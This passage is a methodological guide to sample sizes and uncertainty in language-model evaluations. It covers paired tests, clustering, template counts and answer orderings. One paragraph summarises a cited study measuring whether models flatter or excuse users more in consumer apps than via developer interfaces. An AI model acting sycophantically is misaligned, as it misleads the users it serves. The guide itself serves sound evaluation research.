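In the running example, the model answered the same 100 items with and without the added sentence, and its accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. A researcher who kept only the two totals would have to treat them as scores from separate samples. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or 6.1 points. Comparing the conditions item by item reduces the standard error to 3.7 points, because subtracting an item's score in one condition from its score in the other removes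 the difficulty the item has in both. With a separate set of items for each condition, the researcher would need about 2.7 times as many items per condition for the same precision.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how many items a paired analysis saves, using published results for five open models on four tests. Across the 40 possible comparisons, an unpaired analysis needed 1.33 to 5.39 times as many items as a paired one, with a median of 2.15.

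Under greedy decoding, with answers scored as right or wrong, each item falls into one of four groups.

| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 68 | 4 |
| **Wrong without it** | 10 | 18 |

The 86 items with the same result in both conditions carry no information about which condition is better.

McNemar's test (1947) therefore uses only the items on which the conditions disagree. If the sentence made no difference to accuracy in general, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance that 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 is 0.18, so the improvement is not significant. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, uses this exact version of the test.

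A common approximation squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum. Here the result is (10 − 4)² / (10 + 4), or 2.57, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The exact test is more conservative because only a few splits are possible. An 11-to-3 split gives a p-value of 0.057 and a 12-to-2 split gives 0.013, with no possible value in between. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact test's power was about 3 points lower than the approximation's.

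Five disagreements in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. A comparison with fewer than six disagreements therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, even if the test has 10,000 items.

### Calculating the number of items

Let *D* be the share of items on which the conditions disagree, across the whole question universe, and let *d* be the true difference in accuracy. (In the earlier discussion of repeated runs, *d* stood for the switching rate.) The square of an item's difference is 1 if the conditions disagree and 0 if they agree, so the mean square is *D*. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, *D* − *d*². With *n* independent items,

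standard error = √((*D* − *d*²) / *n*)

The running example has an observed *D* of 0.14 and an observed *d* of 0.06, which gives the familiar 3.7 points.

An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would land above that threshold and half below, so power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So *d* must equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

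*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

The first factor is about 7.85. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points when the conditions disagree on 20% of items, a researcher needs 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,740 items. If they disagree on 10%, about 860 are enough.

| True difference | *D* = 10% | *D* = 20% | *D* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
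| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The smallest entries are rough because the normal approximation is poor when there are few disagreements.

Researchers often have a fixed number of items and want to know what they can detect. Solving the same equation for *d* gives the minimum detectable effect:

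*d* = √(7.85 × *D* / (*n* + 7.85))

With 100 items and a *D* of 20%, the smallest detectable gain is about 12 points. With the running example's *D* of 14%, it is 10 points. At that *D*, detecting a true gain of 6 points would take about 300 items, and detecting one of 3 points about 1,210.

The minimum detectable effect is larger than the threshold for significance. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect is 10 points and the threshold is 7.3 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, warns against confusing the two.

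Kotawala tested the formula on real data from three pairs of models with known gaps of 6 to 10 points, calculating the required number of items for each pair and drawing 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

A researcher who adapts an unpaired sample-size formula by hand can get half the right number of items if the formula counts only one group's variance. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60%, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.30, and the correct number is 1,028 items. The standard formula for two separate groups gives about 1,470 items per group, and multiplying by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives about 1,030. A formula that counts only one group's variance gives 736, which the same adjustment reduces to 515. With 515 items, power would be about 51%.

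### What to put into the formula

The researcher has to supply *D* and *d* before the study, and a pilot can provide an estimate of *D*. If a researcher runs 50 items in both conditions and ten disagree, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The study would then need roughly 1,000 to 2,900 items to detect a 3-point difference. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

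Similar conditions disagree on fewer items, so detecting a given difference between them takes fewer items. Among the ten best models on one version of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala's figures imply that the top two disagreed on only about 3% of items, while the models ranked fifth and sixth disagreed on about 26%. Detecting the 1.2-point gap between the top two would take about 1,700 items. Detecting the larger gap of 1.9 points between fifth and sixth would take about 5,800.

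Variation between repeated greedy runs sets a minimum for *D*. If 12% of scores change when the researcher reruns the same prompts, two conditions will disagree on at least about 12% of items even if the added sentence has no effect.

A pilot's estimate of the effect is too noisy to use for *d*. The researcher should instead use the smallest difference that would matter in practice, after checking that it is realistic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 52 biases that models do not mention in their answers, with an average size of 3.4 points and a range of 1.5 to 6.0. Detected effects tend to be overestimates, so the true average is probably smaller. A study with 100 items would miss most effects of this size.

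Underpowered comparisons are an old problem in language research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the average improvement claimed on three popular test sets was much smaller than the smallest improvement those sets could reliably detect.

Many current comparisons also use too few test items. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, a stricter standard than statistical significance. In the first dataset, 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions.

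*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, reports what its 322 items can detect. It uses a 1% significance threshold, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42 standard errors. Pairs of systems in the top five disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items, or about 12. The smallest detectable gap is also 3.6 points, so one system would have to win nearly all of those 12 items for the difference to be detectable. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, so the benchmark can't rank them reliably. Each language has about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems within each language.

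A study that tests many sentences or models needs a stricter threshold and therefore more items. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.23 and the required number of items rises by a factor of 2.11. The researcher who needed 1,740 items for one comparison would need about 3,700.

### Miller's general formula

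The calculation so far assumes scores of 0 and 1 and no variation between runs. Miller gives a formula that also covers partial scores and sampled answers:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² / *K*_A + σ_B² / *K*_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two expected scores. The other terms are the average variances between runs in conditions A and B, each divided by the number of runs per item. Miller's formula assumes that both conditions use the same items, because ω² subtracts the covariance between the two sets of scores, although Kotawala describes the formula as unpaired.

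With sampling, extra runs can make much smaller effects detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 items, going from one run per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, the terms for runs are zero, so ω² equals *D* − *d*² and the formula reduces to the one for right-or-wrong scores.

Miller's best-known example sets δ to 3 points, assumes no variation between runs and takes ω² to be 1/9. It requires 969 items, and Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. The 969 is well below the 1,740 calculated above because Miller's scores are probabilities of the correct next token, spread evenly from 0 to 1. On most items the two scores therefore differ by a fraction, whereas greedy scores differ by a full point or not at all. A greedy comparison would have the same variance as Miller's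 example if the conditions disagreed on about 11% of items.

Miller also appears to make an arithmetic error in giving the variance of the difference as 1/9. Miller assumes that each set of scores has a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 1/24, and the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. With that variance, the required number of items is 727. A value of 1/9 would be correct if the correlation were one third.

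With greedy decoding, each of Miller's probabilities would become 0 or 1. If the relationship between the models' scores follows the usual bell-shaped pattern, the models would disagree on about a third of items, and detecting a 3-point difference would require about 2,800 items. Using the probabilities instead reduces the number of items needed by almost three quarters. However, greedy decoding might also change the size of the difference.

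### Items that share a source

These formulas assume that items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less evidence than five unrelated questions.

A clustered standard error allows for this. The researcher subtracts the overall mean from each score, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total and adds the squares together:

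clustered standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / *n*

Suppose the mean score is 0.72 and a model answers two questions about one passage correctly. Each score is 0.28 above the mean. Counted separately, the two items add 0.28² + 0.28², or 0.16, to the sum of squared deviations. Counted as a group, they add 0.56², or 0.31. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the group adds less than the separate items would. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the usual one when scores within a group tend to agree. If every item is its own group, the two formulas give almost the same result.

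Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages, and MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
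|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

To compare conditions, the researcher applies the same formula to the differences in score. The correction is often smaller because a difficult passage lowers scores in both conditions, and much of its effect cancels out. The correction can still be large if the added sentence helps with some passages and not with others.

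To plan a study, the researcher multiplies the required number of items by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between the differences of two items in the same group. With five items per passage and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the 1,740 items become about 3,100. Writing more questions about the same passages soon adds little. With 20 passages and the same *ρ*, no number of questions per passage can provide more evidence than 100 independent items.

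Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much the number of problem outlines matters, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic problems that repeats each outline many times with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems at a time, with 16 sampled answers to each. When the problems came from 100 different outlines, the standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten outlines, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% confidence intervals were equally wide in both cases, and with ten outlines they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

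Correcting for groups after the fact works poorly when there are few groups. Qiu also calculated intervals by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to clustered standard errors. With ten outlines, these intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, they contained it 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two code repositories, and never when all 40 came from one, because a single repository provides no evidence about how much repositories differ.

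Qiu corrects for this by estimating *ρ* from earlier results and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%. Qiu estimated *ρ* from other problems for GSM-Symbolic and from other systems' published results for SWE-bench.

How test items should be grouped depends on the claim. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of unresolved gaps between models rose from four to six out of nine. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, but the number of items needed to detect that gap rose from 432 to 13,621 because most of it came from a few subjects. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a larger population of subjects. If the researcher cares only about these 14 in fixed proportions, differences between subjects are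 not sampling error. Similarly, Qiu found that intervals for a set of 500 mathematics problems were much too narrow when the mix of topics and difficulty levels varied from draw to draw, but the problem disappeared when the mix was fixed.

### Small samples

The usual confidence interval also becomes unreliable when there are few items. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating the mean of a large sample as normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and checked how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

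With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed scores, were also too narrow.

If a model gets 19 of 20 items right, the usual confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 85% to 105%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

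Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy compatible with the observed score, given the standard error that accuracy would produce. A Bayesian interval comes from treating all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updating on the results. With *S* right answers out of *n*, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *n* − *S*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Standard statistical software calculates both intervals. For 19 out of 20, both run from 76% to 99%. For 72 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 62% to 80%, close to the usual 63% to 81%.

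The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better.

For paired comparisons and grouped items, they found that standard non-Bayesian intervals, including those based on clustered standard errors, were too narrow in small samples. They recommend Bayesian models that represent the pairing or groups directly, and provide code. A researcher who only wants to know whether a paired difference is significant can use the exact version of McNemar's test.

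### When the count is zero

Safety researchers often report that a behavior never occurred. Suppose a model refuses all 30 harmful requests in a test. The observed compliance rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true rate across similar requests could be well above zero.

If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 30 prompts, the limit is 9.5%, so 0 out of 30 is compatible with a rate of about 10%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 11.4% by Wilson's method and 11.6% by the exact Clopper–Pearson method.

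When none of *n* prompts produces a case, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at about 3/*n*. A researcher therefore needs about 300 prompts with no cases to show that a rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Thirty rewordings of one request would provide much less evidence than 30 different requests. A limit calculated from greedy answers does not apply to sampled ones.

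The rule also applies when two conditions agree on every item. If an added sentence changes none of 100 scores, the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero. But the conditions could still disagree on up to about 3% of all such items, so the sentence could raise or lower accuracy by up to about 3 points.

With few items, even a striking contrast may not be significant. If a model complies with 5 of 30 requests in one condition and none of the same 30 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.06, even though all five differences are in the same direction.

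### Two recent studies

Liu and colleagues tested a steering method, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, on four sets of questions with greedy decoding. On the 229-item set, steering raised a small model's accuracy from 58.5% to 63.3%, a net gain of 11 items. On the 254-item set, the net gain was four items. The 95% intervals for these scores were about ±6 points, and they concede that the results do not support firm claims of statistical significance.

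Those intervals describe each method's score separately, so they are wider than a paired comparison would require. Whether the gain of 11 items is significant depends on how many items changed. The exact p-value would be 0.03 if 17 items improved and 6 got worse, but about 0.14 if 28 improved and 17 got worse. With 229 items, the minimum detectable effect is 5.8 points for a *D* of 10% and 8.1 points for a *D* of 20%, so the test had less than 80% power to detect a true gain of 4.8 points in either case.

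The paper also points out that accuracy rose on all four sets for both of the main models. If these eight comparisons were independent, they would all go the same way by chance only about one time in 128. They are not independent, because both models answered the same questions, but the consistency is still some evidence that the method works.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether four models flatter or excuse users more in consumer apps than through developer interfaces. Using G\*Power, a program for planning sample sizes, they calculated in advance that they would need 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 57% with 80% power.

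That calculation assumed independent observations, but the study gave the same prompts to every model in every condition. Klem and Peters therefore treated 796 as a rough guide and used 1,000 distinct prompts for each part of the study. They submitted each prompt three times in the apps and clustered the analysis by prompt, so that three answers to one prompt did not count as three prompts. Three of the models also answered every prompt once at temperature zero.

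The plan was reasonable under the paired formula. If the answers in the two conditions were unrelated, they would disagree on half the prompts, and detecting a 7-point difference would take about 790 prompts, nearly the same as in the original calculation. If they disagreed on 30%, about 470 would be enough. However, the study corrected for 12 comparisons in its main set of tests, which raises the requirement by about 75%. It would then need about 830 prompts at 30% disagreement and about 1,390 at 50%, in which case 1,000 would be too few.

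Most of the differences turned out to be much larger than planned for. Eleven of the 16 comparisons between apps and developer interfaces showed gaps of more than 7 points, and the largest was 39. Two of the other five were also significant, with gaps of 5.6 and 4.5 points.

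## How many prompts and answer orderings are needed

Extra items can't make up for too few templates, but researchers can often use more of both without paying for more runs.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 runs

Let *T*, *I* and *TI* stand for the variance components of templates, items and their interaction, which includes any run noise. (*TI* is a single quantity, not *T* times *I*.) With *n* items in each of *p* templates, the variance of the mean score is then, as before,

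Var = *T*/*p* + *I*/*n* + *TI*/(*pn*)

The template component shrinks only with the number of different templates, *p*, the item component only with the number of different items, *n*, and the component for their combinations only with the number of different combinations, *pn*.

This example uses *T* = 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for template effects), *I* = 0.12 and *TI* = 0.08. The three add up to about 0.20, the total variance of right-or-wrong scores when accuracy is near 72%. The table compares the results of three designs with 1,000 runs each.

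| Design | From templates | From items | From interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, 1,000 items | 0.00250 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 5.2 points |
| Ten templates, each with the same 100 items | 0.00025 | 0.00120 | 0.00008 | 3.9 points |
| Ten templates shared out over 1,000 items, one template per item | 0.00025 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 2.1 points |

With one template, the true standard error is 5.2 points, although the usual formula reports 1.4.

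Running the same 100 items in ten templates, rather than 1,000 different items in one template, divides the template variance by ten but multiplies the item variance by ten, because the model answers only 100 different questions. Splitting 1,000 different items among the ten templates avoids the increase in item variance and still takes only 1,000 runs.

The researcher shuffles the items and assigns 100 to each of the ten templates. Without the shuffle, one template might get most of the easy questions. Because each template gets different items, the ten template averages are independent, and the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by √10. With only ten averages, the 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

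The shortcut fails when every template uses the same items. An unusually hard or easy set of items then shifts all ten averages together, so their spread doesn't reflect this source of error. In the example, the shortcut would give a standard error of about 1.8 points, when the true value is 3.9.

A researcher with a rule for generating templates can draw a new one for every item. All three components are then divided by 1,000, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The usual formula is correct here because each score is an independent draw of both an item and a template.

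### When to run every item in every template

Splitting items among templates works best when there are many items. With only 100 items, using one template for all of them gives a standard error of 6.7 points from 100 runs. Splitting them among ten templates lowers it to 4.7 points with the same number of runs. Running all 100 items in all ten templates lowers it to 3.9 points but takes ten times as many runs.

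That can be worthwhile when experts have to write and grade the items. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, has 236 questions with reference answers and scoring rubrics. It uses up to ten wordings for each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model. The extra wordings reduce the error due to wording, but conclusions about questions in general still rest on a sample of only 222.

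A crossed design, in which every item appears in every template, is also better for comparing templates. When two templates use the same 100 items, item difficulty cancels out, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.08/100), or 4.0 points. If each template uses a separate set of 100 items, the standard error is √(2 × 0.20/100), or 6.3 points.

Only a crossed design can show how often changing the template changes the answer to a particular item, and it is the simplest way to separate *I* from *TI*. A researcher can estimate the components in a small crossed study, then divide the templates among the items in the main study.

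### How many templates an effect needs

In an experiment with two conditions, the number of templates needed depends on how much the effect varies among them. Suppose that adding "Read every option before you answer" raises accuracy by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points across templates. If the gains are normally distributed, the instruction lowers accuracy in almost a quarter of templates.

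Even with unlimited items, each template provides only one measurement of the gain. The calculation is therefore the same as for items, with templates as the units. If *d* is the average effect and *s* is its standard deviation across templates, the number of templates needed for 80% power is about

*p* = 7.85 × *s*² / *d*² + 2

The formula adds 2 because the researcher must estimate *s* from the same few templates. With *d* = 3 and *s* = 4, it gives 16 templates. The study would need only 6 if *s* were 2 points, and 58 if *s* were 8 points.

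Sixteen templates give 80% power only if the number of items is practically unlimited. With a finite number, the researcher needs more templates to compensate for the error from items. Each item appears in one template and runs in both conditions, and the table assumes that the two conditions disagree on 20% of items. At that rate, 80% power would require about 1,740 items if the gain were the same in every template.

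| Templates | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 16 | No number is enough |
| 20 | about 8,400 |
| 30 | about 3,700 |
| 50 | about 2,500 |
| 100 | about 2,000 |

Going from 20 templates to 50 saves nearly 6,000 items, or 12,000 runs. Templates usually take much less work to write than items, so a researcher should rarely stop at the minimum number of templates.

The number of templates needed depends on the size of the effect and how much it varies between templates. One template may be enough for a large effect that hardly varies, while 50 may be too few for a small effect that changes direction between templates. The researcher needs an estimate of *s*, which can come from a pilot.

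### Planning from a pilot

Suppose the researcher tries ten templates on the same 100 items, with and without the added sentence, for 2,000 runs. The ten measured gains have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, or a variance of 0.0030. If noise from having only 100 items accounts for 0.0014 of this, the variance of the true gains is the remaining 0.0016, and *s* is its square root, 4 points.

This estimate is rough because it comes from ten templates. The true *s* could easily be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.3 points, so the main study might need as few as 9 templates or as many as 49. As with items, planning for the upper part of the range is safer.

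Pilots with only two or three templates provide very little information about *s*. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated studies in which a language model graded 210 written answers under three wordings of its instructions. The model always gave an answer the same grade under the same wording, so repeated runs of one wording would agree perfectly however badly it graded. Over 200 simulated studies, the average estimate of the variance due to wording was 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so the typical error was about as large as the variance being estimated.

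The formal version of this approach is generalizability theory, which education researchers developed to plan tests. First, a generalizability study measures the variance components in a pilot. A decision study then puts them into a formula, such as the error formula at the start of this section, to predict how precise other designs would be.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, applied the theory to 16 models that rated mathematics lessons from transcripts. Each model received three types of prompt, which gave basic instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or included more detail from the scoring guide. They compared each rating with a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned and divided the variance of the squared error among its sources.

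| Source of variance | Median share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2% | 0% to 58% |
| Model | 7% | 2% to 18% |
| Model, prompt and transcript together | 14% | 4% to 17% |
| Model, aspect of teaching and transcript together | 19% | 5% to 23% |
| Remaining variation | 24% | 6% to 29% |

Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the prompt is unlikely to bring large, reliable improvements. The 2% estimate supports this, but its interval extends to 58%. The study collected 103,148 ratings but had only three observations for estimating the average effect of a prompt. The interactions are better evidence because they involve many combinations of models and transcripts. The 14% in the table suggests that a prompt often helped a particular model on some transcripts and hurt it on others.

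Their decision study asks how many models and prompts a researcher would have to average over to measure the error that all of them share on a given transcript and aspect of teaching. The answer takes the form of a reliability, which is the variance of interest divided by itself plus the error variance. The shared error accounts for about 4% of the total variance. Using the median shares, the reliability with *m* models and *p* prompts is roughly

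0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19/*m* + 0.02/*p* + 0.24/(*mp*))

With one model and one prompt, the reliability is about 0.08. Using three prompts raises it to 0.13, while using 16 models with one prompt raises it to 0.46. With 16 models and three prompts, the formula gives 0.63, close to the 0.66 that Hardy and Kim calculated from the full distributions. In this case, adding models would raise reliability much more than adding prompts, but a researcher could not have known that without the pilot.

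### Pilots for choosing the number of runs

When answers are sampled, the same method can show how many times to run each prompt. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many brands models name when people ask for recommendations. If *V* is the variance between the average results of different prompts and *E* is the variance between runs of one prompt, the reliability of an average over *n* runs is *V*/(*V* + *E*/*n*). Setting this to 0.80 and solving for *n* gives

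*n* = 4 × *E* / *V*

For a reliability of 0.90, the 4 becomes a 9.

The number of runs needed depended heavily on the prompts. In a study that put 250 different questions to three models, *V* was 0.414 and *E* was 0.080, so one run of each question was enough. In another, five wordings of one question about gifts had a *V* of 0.006 and an *E* of 0.082 when Gemini answered them. For these values, the rule gives 56 runs, with a 95% interval that starts at 19 and has no upper limit. The number is so large because the five wordings produced nearly the same average.

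The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for every study. The second version withdrew these recommendations because an error in the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data, and the corrected results did not support any fixed number.

Reliability can be a misleading way to judge a model because it depends on how much the measured items differ. In another of Zhu's simulations, a grader with a constant error rate had a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the graded answers varied in quality. For planning an experiment, the standard error of the effect is usually a more useful target than reliability.

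*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends running 100 random items ten times each, then choosing the number of runs per item, *K*, so that *E*[*σ*ᵢ²]/*K* is much smaller than Var(*x*), in Miller's notation. Under greedy decoding, this pilot and Żatuchin's rule both lead to one run per prompt, so the remaining runs can be used for more templates.

### Estimating many templates from few runs

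A researcher may want to know how scores are distributed across templates as well as their average. Dividing the runs among many templates gives a good estimate of the average, but it doesn't measure each template well. With 200 runs divided among 100 templates, each template gets two items, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the spread of those scores would be almost entirely noise.

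PromptEval is a method for this problem, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced. It combines information from all the templates and items in one statistical model. Each template has a number *θ* for how well it works, and each item has a number *β* for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*))

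Educational testers use the Rasch model to compare students who have answered different questions. Here, templates take the place of students, with *θ* measuring how well a template performs and *β* measuring how hard an item is. If a template has a *θ* of 1, the language model has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a *β* of 0 and a 27% chance with a *β* of 2. A template that did well on hard items therefore gets a higher estimate than one that did equally well on easy items.

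The method works in four steps:

1. Software chooses which combinations to run. It repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with a new item that also has the fewest runs. This keeps the numbers balanced, whereas purely random choices would leave some templates with hardly any runs.
2. It estimates every *θ* and *β* from the results by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
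3. For each template, it combines the observed scores with predicted scores for the items that the template did not receive.
4. It sorts the estimated template scores to find their median and other percentiles.

More advanced versions also use the text of the templates, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. The text features might include the number of line breaks or a numerical summary of the wording.

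Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on data from three benchmarks, where they already knew the score of every template. They used 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs per task. With 200 runs, about 1% of the combinations of template and question, most versions of PromptEval estimated the median template's score accurately. Estimating the 5th and 95th percentiles usually took more runs. For MMLU, they report accurate estimates across 100 templates with as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that is roughly 28,000 runs instead of 1.4 million.

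The method describes only the templates that the researcher supplies, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative set. It also assumes that a better template raises the chance of success on every item. If a template helps with long questions but hurts with short ones, the basic model treats the pattern as noise. A researcher who wants only the average across templates can average the balanced runs without using the statistical model.

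*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for choosing how many versions of a whole benchmark to run. The researcher first sets a target, such as a probability of at least 90% that the average score is within 1 point of the true average. The researcher then defines the permitted changes, such as paraphrased instructions, different option labels or extra spaces. Next, a fairly cheap reference model answers 100 randomly altered versions of the benchmark.

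The software draws many subsets of each size from those 100 versions and checks how far each subset's average lies from the average of all 100. The main study then uses the smallest subset size for which this difference is nearly always within 1 point. The recipe applies the same test to the variance of the scores.

Lior and colleagues evaluated five models on three benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reference model. The number of versions needed depended on both the benchmark and the model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many versions as the 70B model, so a pilot on a small model may show how many versions are enough for a larger one, although this comparison involved only two closely related models.

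The recipe can give too few versions when scores vary a lot, because it uses the average of the 100 pilot versions as the true average. A subset's average necessarily approaches the pilot average as the subset grows toward 100. If scores vary across versions with a standard deviation of 5 points, subsets of 49 would pass the test, but getting within 1 point of the average over all possible versions with the same confidence would take about 96. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the shortfall is smaller, because the recipe gives 26 versions and 35 are needed.

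The 1-point target also covers only the error from the choice of version. GPQA-Diamond, one of the three benchmarks, has 198 questions, so for a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of 3.6 points. Averaging over many versions can reduce the part of this error that comes from the interaction between wording and questions, but not the rest.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) used ReliableEval's method to write its variants but capped them at ten per question. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) applies the idea of a pilot to software that searches for the best prompt. Such software often tests each candidate on a small fixed number of items. On one difficult benchmark, scores from batches of ten items had a standard error of about 15 points, far larger than most differences between prompts. The paper's method, BudgetAPO, measures the noise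 on each task before the search and sets the number of items accordingly. With one model, an existing method needed five times as many calls to match BudgetAPO.

Researchers may need fewer wordings to rank models than to report a score. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and took the most probable token as the answer. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed fairly stable because paraphrasing affected many of the models in a similar way. However, the models ranged from near chance to 87% accuracy, and paraphrasing is less likely to reorder models whose scores are far apart. When Lior and colleagues compared five leading models, the ranges of scores often overlapped, and a researcher could have chosen a wording to favor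 a particular model.

### Answer orderings

Unlike templates, the possible answer orderings can be counted. If a study runs all 24 orderings of four answer options, the orderings add no sampling error, and the result requires no assumption about a wider population of orderings.

A partial set of orderings also gives a smaller standard error than the formula for templates suggests. Drawing *q* of *Q* orderings without replacement multiplies the variance due to the choice of orderings by (*Q* − *q*)/(*Q* − 1). If accuracy varies across the 24 orderings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the choice of orderings contributes a standard error of 1.9 points with four random orderings, 0.8 with twelve and none with all 24.

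Drawing orderings without replacement also prevents wasted runs. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a study of how easily models abandon correct answers, drew five orderings independently for each of 3,000 items. For 23% of the items, two of the five were the same.

Testing 100 items with all 24 answer orderings takes 2,400 runs per condition. This takes little compute when the answer is a single letter, but it covers only 100 items. If the researcher has 1,000 items and wants an average, it is better to assign each item one random ordering and use it in both conditions. Each of the 24 orderings then applies to about 42 items. Items with an option such as "none of the above" need exceptions, because that option has to stay last.

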